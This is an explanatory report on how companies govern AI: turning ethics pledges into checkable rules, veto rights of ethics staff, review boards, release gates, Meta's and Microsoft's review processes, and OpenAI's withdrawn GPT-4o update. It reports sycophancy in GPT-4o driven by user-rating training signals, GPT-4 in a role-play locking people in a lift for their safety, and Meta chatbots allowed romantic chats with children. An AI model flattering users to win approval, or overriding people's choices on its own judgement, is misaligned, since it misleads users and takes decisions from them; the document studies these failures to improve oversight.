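Limits on access, spending and recipients can be checked against data that computers already record. Fairness can be measured, but people disagree about how. Autonomy and dignity depend on who is involved and what has happened between them, so a fixed rule covers only part of them. Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency. The interviewees discussed privacy and security requirements most. One interviewee's team had gone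 through its data to make sure no frame showed a person, which is a demanding but clear rule. Human, social and environmental wellbeing often remained an indirect objective that nobody could verify.

Many written rules leave out details needed to check them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,361 instructions that 64 popular software projects had written for AI coding agents. A computer system could in principle observe whether the agent followed 83% of them. But only 26.4% of those observable instructions, or about 22% of the total, included everything a check would need. Most of the other observable instructions depended on facts about the project, and some depended on the task, such as "Do not update dependencies without approval." Ethical commitments are probably harder to check than software projects' rules, which mostly concern files and commands.

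Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used language models to split four documents into single rules and tag those with an objective pass-or-fail test. The tagged share was 85.7% for the American health privacy rule HIPAA, 75% for Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, 43.6% for the parts they used of an AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and 33.3% for Articles 8–15 of the EU AI Act. Because a model assigned the tags, the exact percentages are uncertain. Microsoft's score is high for a corporate ethics standard, but only seven of its 140 rules could be tested by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs. Tests of the others rely on evidence such as logs, settings and attestations, so a company could pass most of them without anyone reading the answers its AI gave customers.

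The technology for enforcing rules is more developed than the rules themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use. Six monitor the model, seven verify the evidence about it and seven restrict what it does. The ratings draw mainly on documentation from four large providers. Fifteen mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use, including filters on a model's output and gates that compare an agent's proposed action with a written policy. Two more could be ready within about three years, two need further research and one is speculative.

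These ratings cover whether the technology is available, not how well it withstands attack. Ansari considers 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a hostile user with few resources, but only three against one with the resources of an intelligence service. The count of 15 also assumes that the company running the model cooperates, so it does not show how well the mechanisms would restrain a team that wants to get around them. A company can buy a policy gate and fill in a list of permitted recipients this week, but no provider can supply the definition of dignity that the gate would need to enforce that principle.

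### Letting a model judge each case

A company can skip much of the work of turning principles into rules by giving its written policy to a language model and having the model assess each case. The model could flag the sentence about the bill that doubled in March, which a search for account numbers would miss. It could also apply "treat customers with dignity" to a condescending reply that nobody had foreseen.

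Lawyers know this as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because drivers know in advance what it forbids, whereas "drive carefully" is a standard because a court decides what it required after the accident. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules because judgement can adapt to new situations. It accepts that this sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It favours clear rules when errors are severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply when a stranger asks for invoices.

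*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the lost predictability. GPT-4, an older model, played a robot that operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. Told later that time had passed, it released them because further confinement might do more harm than good. The model had changed its interpretation of the same laws.

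He and colleagues tested a panel of models on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. The models judged more consistently after the researchers revised ambiguous rules or added instructions on how to interpret them. But models can agree and still be wrong, and a single model's answer can obscure the ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can refer to changing land for its looks, maintaining plants or modifying an environment. The model's answer presented one contested reading as fact and sidelined the alternatives that were central to the dispute. A model that decides whether sharing an invoice is "appropriate" could do the same thousands of times a day.

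If software is to settle the clear conditions and a model is to judge the rest, somebody has to sort them first. Rhodes tested whether models can do the sorting. Of 231 conditions taken from the EU AI Act and American financial guidance, GPT-4o assigned 41 to software, while Llama 3.1 assigned 145. On the rules of a working agent, all the models tended to assign conditions to software, so questions that needed judgement would never have reached a judge. A newer reasoning model did worse, assigning to software 92% of the agent conditions that needed judgement. The reference answers also came from a language model, so the error rates are less certain than the disagreement between models. Automated sorting may be unavoidable for a bank that faces thousands of outside regulations, but a company with a dozen pledges of its own can have people sort them in advance.

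For the invoices, the company could apply the fixed rule first, then let a model hold additional messages but never release one that the rule has blocked. The model could catch disclosures that the rule misses, and a stranger who fooled it still couldn't get any record that the rule alone would have held back. However, some harmless messages would have to wait for the privacy officer.

### Does a checkable rule displace the value?

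A common objection to such rules is that people start to treat the checkable version as the value itself. *ArGen* (2025), which presents a method for training models on written principles, including some from Indian Dharmic traditions, concedes that turning philosophical concepts into machine-readable rules is "inherently reductive". The care robot and the hiring system show how this can go wrong. The robot's rule treated assent as equivalent to autonomy, so it left an unconscious person, who could not assent, on the floor. The hiring system could pass two fairness tests by selecting unqualified people.

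The usual argument is that a value doesn't constrain anyone unless someone checks that it is followed. In the corporation that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, some units looked only at performance, even though they were subject to the same fairness principle as the others. Datla and colleagues ran a small test of what checking adds. They compared an AI assistant with and without three output rules derived from HIPAA on 60 prompts. The share of answers that broke a rule was 34% without the rules and 5% with them. Another language model graded the answers against those same rules, so the result shows that the rules constrained the assistant but not that they captured everything patients mean by privacy.

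Both sides have a point. A company can pass a check without keeping its promise, but removing the check wouldn't necessarily make customers safer. A company can take the objection seriously by keeping the original pledge in force and giving it priority over the rule. A customer whose invoices went to a dismissed accountant could then complain that the company broke its promise even though the email passed the check, and the company would have to change the rule as well as apologise.

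The objection is stronger for dignity and autonomy, because only a small part of either can be checked. A list of banned insults will catch few humiliating replies and may persuade managers that the problem is solved. The company would do better to leave such cases to a person or keep the agent away from them. Calinescu and colleagues go further and count cancelling a project as a good outcome when the people involved cannot agree on workable rules for it.

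## Who inside a company can stop a deployment?

Cancelling or delaying a project takes someone with the authority to do so. Suppose the support agent is due to launch on Friday. On Wednesday, the company's AI ethics officer discovers that the consent check looks only at the first recipient of a message, so an invoice can still reach a stranger who is copied in. The product manager wants to launch anyway and fix the check next month. Whether the launch goes ahead on Friday depends on whether the officer has the authority to stop or delay it, and can use that authority without serious personal consequences.

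### From advice to veto

An ethics officer may hold any of five rights over a launch, and the job title rarely reveals which.

| Right | What the officer can do | What the product manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion | Ignore it, or never ask for it |
| Be consulted | Expect the team to ask before launching | Listen, then launch |
| Escalate | Take the disagreement to a senior manager | Launch if that manager agrees, and perhaps while waiting |
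| Withhold a required signature | Leave the approval incomplete | Find somebody else who is allowed to sign |
| Veto | Refuse the launch | Fix the problem, or appeal to someone above both of them |

A required signature and a veto can both stop a launch, but the signature requirement is easier to get around. If an officer refuses to sign but the officer's manager may sign instead, the product manager can ask the officer's manager for approval. A veto holds until the team fixes the problem or the chief executive or the board reverses it. Few vetoes inside a company are absolute, because the board can usually replace whoever holds them.

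An ethics commitment doesn't bind a team that can waive it alone. If the team only has to seek advice or consult others, it still makes the decision itself. Escalating the decision to a senior manager takes it away from the team only if the launch waits for the manager's answer and the manager doesn't share the team's targets.

### What the right is worth in practice

An ethics officer's power depends heavily on the reporting line, the budget and job security, as well as on the formal right to stop a deployment, according to interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from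 their employer's lawyers.

An officer who reports to the head of product has to seek support from someone whose success depends on launches. One former ethics worker recalled that sometimes no vice-president would back the team when an ethical problem threatened a launch. Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, so a delay also hurt everyone above the ethics team.

Budget matters because ethics workers need evidence to object to a deployment. Testing whether a system treats groups differently may require new data and labels and weeks of staff time. Ethics workers without money for this tried to persuade product teams to pay for it from their project budgets, so a team could avoid an unwelcome finding by declining to fund the test.

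Whether an officer uses a formal right to stop a deployment depends on job security. One interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the person telling teams to cancel a product just before launch, with no protection if they resented it. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made things worse because they could break up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on.

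Control over the release system matters most on the day of deployment. If any engineer on the team can publish the agent, the team can deploy it despite the officer's refusal. The officer can keep the agent offline when the release software requires the officer's approval and the product team cannot change that setting.

Staff without these sources of power, whom Ali and colleagues call "ethics entrepreneurs", have to rely on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams build a better product. Another identified the most influential person on each team and made sure that person attended the presentation. This sometimes worked. But ethics workers tended to focus on teams that cared and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so the teams most in need of scrutiny could get the least. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology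 firms about such work. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

In an earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) found responsible AI practitioners in even weaker positions. Of the 26 people they interviewed from 19 organisations in late 2019, 11 did this work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Several said their seniority was the reason colleagues listened to their concerns. Others got attention by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out. Still, in several companies, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were heading for deployment, and their results led the company to create a full-time team.

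Both studies recruited many participants through personal contacts and referrals. Like most research on responsible AI work, they document how little authority staff felt they had but don't measure how many harmful systems companies deployed as a result.

### Review boards

A committee can be harder to ignore than one officer. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people between July and September 2023 for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). The participants built, used or evaluated AI in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them worked with a board that reviewed algorithms: four in health care, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

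Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead. The technology and government boards lacked this power, as did one health board, which reviewed systems only when developers asked. Of the five, both finance boards needed consensus and one health board needed unanimity, which gives each member something close to a veto. Another health board decided by majority, so a lone privacy expert could be outvoted. On the fifth, the co-chairs decided and the other members in effect advised them.

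The two finance firms found it easier to add boards because financial firms have long employed model risk officers, who check the statistical models behind decisions such as lending. Reviewing AI became part of these officers' jobs. The two firms' boards covered every model and adjusted the depth of review to the risk. One finance interviewee said that a low-risk model could be approved almost instantly, while a complex one took between two weeks and a month. Five of the other six boards relied on volunteers, and one participant found it hard to get reviews on time because the volunteers' main jobs came first. Ten of the 17 interviewees named integration with existing governance as a condition for success, more than named any other condition.

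A single officer with power over approvals has some advantages over a board. Four participants worked in organisations with such an officer, and they valued quick decisions and clear responsibility. But one person may have too much work, too little expertise or a conflict of interest, and the arrangement may collapse when that person leaves.

Hadley and colleagues concluded that boards were among the more effective approaches, but the evidence is mostly participants' opinion. Nearly all participants struggled to define success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one finance interviewee pointed to the lack of public failures. That measure can't distinguish a board that stopped dangerous systems from one that never encountered any. Thirteen of the 17 participants also described tension between responsible AI and profit. One said that responsible AI staff were often among the first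 to be fired because employers judged them by measures designed for people who write code.

### Who gets the job

Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz surveyed American companies between February and July 2023 for *Responsible AI Management*. A privacy professionals' association emailed the survey to 35,000 people and other groups shared it too, but only 75 usable responses came back. Of the respondents, 60% said their company had made a specific person responsible for managing AI responsibly, and 56% reported an internal committee.

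That person was most often a privacy specialist. Nearly 60% of the companies that described the role had given it at least partly to someone with privacy expertise, compared with about 40% each for ethics or risk specialists and for data analysts. This may partly reflect who received the survey. About 28% named an AI ethics or responsible AI officer, but that is only about ten companies, since the percentages imply that only about 36 answered this question.

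The survey shows who is responsible, but the 14 management activities it covered did not include the power to block a release. The position could also be weak, since only 19% of companies considered responsible AI when assessing employees' performance or setting their pay. At the others, a product manager who overruled the ethics officer and launched on time would probably get a better review than one who waited.

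The review by Deng and colleagues suggests such jobs have become more common since then. Court cases against Meta in 2026, discussed below, provide some of the most specific evidence of what happens when such staff object.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The first line is the team that provides the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance staff, who help that team and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors.

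At the support desk, the product manager and engineers would be responsible for making the consent check work. Privacy and compliance staff would help them write the rule and question weak tests. Months later, an internal auditor might compare a sample of sent invoices with customers' consents, using whatever records the system had kept, and report any mismatches to the board.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to companies that develop advanced AI. Research and product leads would own the risks of their projects, and the executive in charge of research or product development would be ultimately responsible. The risk, legal and compliance teams would support and challenge them. Internal audit would commission outside tests, look for loopholes in company policies and report to the directors. Part-time directors need these reports because they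 otherwise depend on executives for information about the executives' own work. When Schuett wrote, the large technology companies had internal auditors but did not appear to use the full model, and medium-sized AI laboratories usually had neither an audit team nor a dedicated risk team.

The three lines of defense model reduces the chance that everyone assumes a risk is somebody else's job, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop a launch. In Schuett's version, lawyers belong to the second line if they only give opinions, and to the first if they have the power to decide. An auditor who finds a serious problem can tell the board, which can order changes or replace the chief executive, but this is slow. Critics in other industries complain that internal auditors intervene too late and sometimes side with management. They also point out that the second line may see only what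 the first chooses to show it.

The model is widely used, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the study was small and measured only perceptions. Schuett acknowledges that the case for using the model in AI companies rests mainly on plausibility.

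### What directors owe

Directors have a legal reason to want these reports. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. This is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 decision in a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company. Caremark had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients, and the shareholders accused the directors of failing to prevent this.

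In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders can win such a case by showing either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or control, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. The directors must have acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. William Allen, the judge in the Caremark case, called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Courts dismiss most of these claims early.

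One shareholder suit that survived was against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream caused three deaths. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for overseeing food safety, the central risk for a company that makes only ice cream. Shareholders also sued the directors of SolarWinds after hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' systems. The board had apparently gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity, but a Delaware court dismissed the claim in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown bad faith and did not allege that the company had broken the law.

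The SolarWinds decision matters for AI ethics because many commitments go beyond what the law requires. If the support agent sends invoices in breach of a privacy statute, shareholders may have the start of a claim. Their case is much weaker if it breaks only a voluntary promise. Any damages would normally go to the company, not to the customer whose invoices leaked. In 2023 a decision about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to corporate officers, so a senior executive in charge of AI might have to report serious warning signs to the board. These cases encourage directors to ask for information about AI risks but don't require that anyone have a veto.

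### A test of sign-off: Meta's chatbot standards

Senior approval doesn't help if the approvers accept the wrong rule. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to Global News' version of the report, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

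Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed and the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. It had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the updated document.

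If Stone's account is right, the signatories approved standards that contradicted Meta's own policy. The reason is not public. If they overlooked the examples in such a long document, they needed shorter documents and tests of the chatbot's actual replies. If they saw the examples and found them acceptable, Meta needed different reviewers, such as child-safety specialists with no stake in the product. A veto would have made a difference only if someone had objected and been overruled. The case doesn't prove that senior sign-off is always useless, since harmful rules that reviewers reject rarely make the news, but here Meta corrected the standards only after a journalist asked about them.

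Later court documents describe staff who did object. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that internal documents filed in a New Mexico lawsuit indicate that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions although safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* reported that the state alleges Meta "rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quoted an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and met resistance from the leaders of the generative AI group. The same communications indicated that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors, so the dispute was partly about which controls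 to use. The state obtained these documents to support its case, and they may not give a complete account.

A former Meta executive gave similar testimony about a different product in Tennessee in August 2026. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*, the executive, who had overseen responsible innovation, said Zuckerberg had shut out her views on the harm that cosmetic surgery image filters do to teenagers. She also described Meta's employees as generally well intentioned about users' safety. On these accounts, people at Meta saw the risks and raised them, but someone else made the decision. Zuckerberg might have been able to override even a formal veto, since he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and therefore the choice of directors.

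### Should ethics staff have a veto?

Some of the practitioners closest to the problem want a veto over AI systems. Rakova and colleagues followed their interviews with a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from employees to board members, a veto that other considerations could not override. This support is unsurprising because the participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI.

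The main objection to giving someone a veto is that teams will avoid that person. An engineer who fears a refusal has reason to ask late, describe the system vaguely or argue that it needs no review. Hadley and colleagues' interviewees reported a similar backlash against institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, which some researchers see as barriers to getting work done. A veto may also lead the product team to leave ethics to whoever holds it. Ali and colleagues found that some teams already treated ethical problems as "somebody else's problem".

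However, most of the ethics workers in that study had no veto, and teams avoided them anyway. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Other teams asked for advice only after training the model, when changes were expensive, and then said they had to launch. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out.

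Compulsory review prevents much of the avoidance. In the finance firms, every model went to the board, so a team could not avoid review by not requesting it, and quick approval of low-risk models limited the burden. A team can still withhold information, which is one reason to have auditors check what reviewers were told. None of these studies compares similar launches with and without a veto. The boards that could block projects were all in finance and health care, where strict regulation may have made teams more cautious anyway.

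A veto is most justified when the harm would be hard to undo and the reason for refusing is easy to check. For most design questions, early advice is probably more useful. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had their best experiences when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea, and teams are more likely to seek early advice from someone who cannot cancel the product. A company can give the advisory role and the veto to different people. At the support desk, an adviser could help the team from the first week with the agent's tone, the wording of its replies and the cases it should hand to a person. The ethics officer would have a veto only over whether the consent check works for every recipient. On Wednesday the officer could show the product manager the message that got through, and the launch would wait until the check blocked it.

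## When does a risk assessment hold back a release?

The ethics officer found the flaw in the consent check two days before the launch and could easily have missed it. Companies that release many AI products try to catch such flaws routinely by requiring a risk assessment before each release. Some of these assessments stop launches, but others are only filed.

### From intake form to release decision

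An assessment usually begins with an intake form, on which the product team states what the system does, who will use it, which data it can read and which actions it can take. The answers place the system in a risk tier, which determines how closely reviewers examine it. A tool that suggests subject lines for emails might need only a short checklist. The support agent belongs in a high tier because it reads account records and writes to strangers. But if the only question on the form is whether the product uses customer data to train a model, the team can truthfully answer no, and the agent may get the short checklist too.

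For a system in a high tier, the team writes an impact assessment, which lists who the system could harm and how badly. For the support agent, these people include customers whose invoices reach strangers and customers who can't get their own invoices. The team then designs a test for each harm and sets a limit on the acceptable result. If the agent exceeds a limit, the team adds a mitigation, such as checking every recipient of a message, and runs all the tests again in case the fix has broken something else. Someone then decides whether to release the agent to everyone, release it to a few customers, delay it or abandon it.

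Mistakes early in this sequence are hard to correct later. If nobody thought of copied-in recipients during the impact assessment, nobody will write a test for them, and the agent will pass every existing test.

Even a thorough assessment binds the team only if the team cannot publish without passing it. Engineers normally publish software through a release system, which assembles a new version and installs it on the company's servers. The company can set this system to refuse any version without a recorded pass, so that skipping the test blocks a release just as failing it does. The pass also has to belong to the exact version being released. Otherwise the team could change the agent's instructions after it passes and release behaviour that nobody has tested. As with the ethics officer's approval, the control fails if the product team can enter the pass itself or has another way to publish.

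### What counts as a pass?

A limit that looks exact can still leave room for argument. Suppose the company that promised to treat job applicants fairly will release its selection system only if the selection rates of two groups differ by no more than 10 percentage points. It tests the system on 400 applicants from each group. The system selects 120 people (30%) from the first group and 88 (22%) from the second. The gap is 8 points, so the system appears to pass.

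Another 400 applicants from each group would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from sample to sample. Here it is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 400) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 2 to 14 points. The result is compatible with a true gap of 3 points and also with one of 13. The estimate meets the 10-point limit, but the test hasn't shown that the system does.

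The company therefore has to specify in the rule whether only the estimate or the whole interval must be below 10 points. If only the estimate must be, a system with a true gap of 12 points will pass about one test in four by luck. A team that can draw new samples has about a 70% chance of getting such a system through at least once in four tries, so the rule should also limit the number of attempts. If the whole interval must be below 10 points, the measured gap can be no more than about 4. A system with a true gap of 5 points, well within the limit, would then fail about six times in ten.

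Testing more people reduces both kinds of error. With a measured gap of 8 points, the company would need roughly 3,700 applicants per group to show that the true gap is below 10. If the harm is serious or hard to undo, it makes sense to run the larger test and require the whole interval to meet the limit. If the harm is minor, it may be enough for the estimate to meet it. The company should choose the rule before the test, because a team that chooses afterwards will be tempted to pick whichever rule its system passes. It should also choose the measure in advance, because the result can depend on it. This system's measured gap is under the 10-point limit, but the system fails the four-fifths test because 22% is only 73% of 30%.

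A test with no failures also leaves uncertainty. If the support agent leaks nothing in 500 test requests, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 10,000 similar requests a month, that would be up to 60 leaked records. This assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but scammers will try to write requests that don't.

### Microsoft's reviews

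Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), published in September, describes how a company with very many AI products organises such reviews. The requirements come from its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that Microsoft has restructured since Datla and colleagues analysed it. One chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops, and a new one covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. Core requirements apply to all AI models, platform services and applications. Scenario requirements add to these in particular cases, such as for agents or for chatbots that hold emotionally sensitive conversations. If Microsoft built the support agent, the team would need to meet the core requirements for applications and the additional ones for agents.

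Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then sends them the requirements for its risk level. Before release, teams submit generative AI products and features for expert review. They submitted nearly 2,500 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten per working day. In calendar year 2024 they submitted just over 1,300, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

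The Sensitive Uses programme is a closer review for systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It received more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. Over 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features.

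These reviewers can set requirements that go beyond the Standard. For Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports, the team met the reviewers' requirements by making sure that a draft cannot enter a patient's record until a radiologist has approved it. Copilot Cowork, like the support agent, can send emails and attachments from a user's account. The user has to approve every action that sends or changes content, unless their initial instructions already gave permission. This exception leaves open how clearly the user must have given permission. For example, a user who writes "deal with the accountant's request" may not have meant to approve sending twelve months of invoices.

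Microsoft also describes some rules that block deployment. Teams that deploy outside applications must check whether the use falls into a restricted category, and they cannot deploy if it does. The teams behind Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, halt deployment if the agent doesn't meet their quality standards. Testers of the image generator MAI-Image-1 noticed that it might depict children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter more sensitive before release and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

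However, the report's chapter on releases does not give the number of cases that reviewers changed, delayed or refused, so the total of 2,500 reviews doesn't show whether they refused any launches. The chapter's three full case studies all end in a release. It describes the results of Copilot Cowork's safety tests only as "a higher degree of resistance", without numbers or a comparison.

A breakdown of cases by outcome, with the main changes reviewers required, would be a better measure of how strict the reviews are than a count of refusals alone, because teams may fix problems early or drop hopeless ideas before submitting them. Microsoft evidently tracks some of this information, since in 2024 it introduced an internal workflow tool with a dashboard that shows which requirements teams have completed. Managers can see when a team has skipped a step, but the team can still launch unless the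 release system reads the same record.

### Software that does the reviewing

Even ten cases a day is modest compared with the load at Meta, which conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) by Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products. That volume makes automation attractive. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments.

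Previously, Meta's product teams could not send an update to all users until human risk assessors had approved it. Under the new process, a team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

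Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed part of this account in an interview with the privacy professionals' association IAPP. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," Sherman said. He confirmed the questionnaire, but said that people write rules in advance for what a product must do, such as when it has to delete data, and software applies them. Problems the software flags and areas the rules don't cover go to a person.

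Meta has a reasonable case for this. Software applies a deletion rule the same way every time, and it can check a proposal while engineers are still writing the code, when changes are easier to make. Experts who don't have to fill in routine forms can spend their time on difficult cases. Human review can also fail. Meta's lawyers and chief ethicist approved the chatbot standards that allowed romantic conversations with children.

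The weak point is deciding which launches count as routine, because that depends largely on the questionnaire, and the people who complete it want to launch. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Even an honest team may fail to recognise that a new feature lets strangers contact teenagers, and software can't flag this unless someone enters it or the software finds it in the code or the product plan.

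In October 2025 Meta went further and cut jobs in its risk organisation (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Protti wrote in a memo that automation had delivered "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" (quoted in Molla, *Meta says it’s replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*). By March 2026, Protti wrote, AI was doing a first pass in most cases while experts double-checked its accuracy.

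Protti's article contains no error rates, so outsiders cannot judge the claim about accuracy. The most important figure is the false negative rate, the share of risky launches that the system approves. Even a low rate may be a problem at volumes like Meta's. If the system approved 20,000 launches a year and 1% of these approvals were wrong, it would approve 200 launches that a person should have stopped or changed. Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. To estimate the error rate, the auditors would have to draw a random sample, investigate each product without relying on the team's own answers, and reach a decision before seeing the system's. Publishing the resulting rate would support Meta's claim better than describing the process again.

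### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

OpenAI had automated tests and human reviewers in April 2025 but still released a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the decision to release the update.

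The engineers had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, the model learns to give answers that score highly on such signals, and people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

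The update then went through the company's usual review. The offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before the public sees it, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of users who still had the old one. Expert testers also talked to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

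No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. With good numbers from its tests, OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the unease of a few experts.

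OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Press reports suggest that the warning was more specific than this. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. According to The Decoder, which summarised reporting by the New York Times, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against the release, but management put engagement first. OpenAI says that the hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy,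 and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If the testers had only a vague feeling, OpenAI mainly needed a test that could measure what they sensed. If they named the problem and managers overruled them, a new test would help only if a bad score could stop the launch.

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. This is a substantial change because it allows an expert's judgement to outweigh favourable test results. But the announcement does not specify how much doubt is enough to block a launch, or who decides. If any tester's doubt could block a launch, OpenAI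 would release very little. If managers weigh each doubt afresh, they can reach the same decision as in April 2025.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps such a promise. A blocked launch usually leaves no public trace, and a bad launch may mean that managers ignored a warning or that nobody gave one. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing, for each update, which behaviour tests it ran, whether expert testers objected and who approved the release. A workable internal rule might let two expert testers hold a release until somebody outside the product team has investigated their concern and recorded the reasons for going ahead.

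### Updates too small to review

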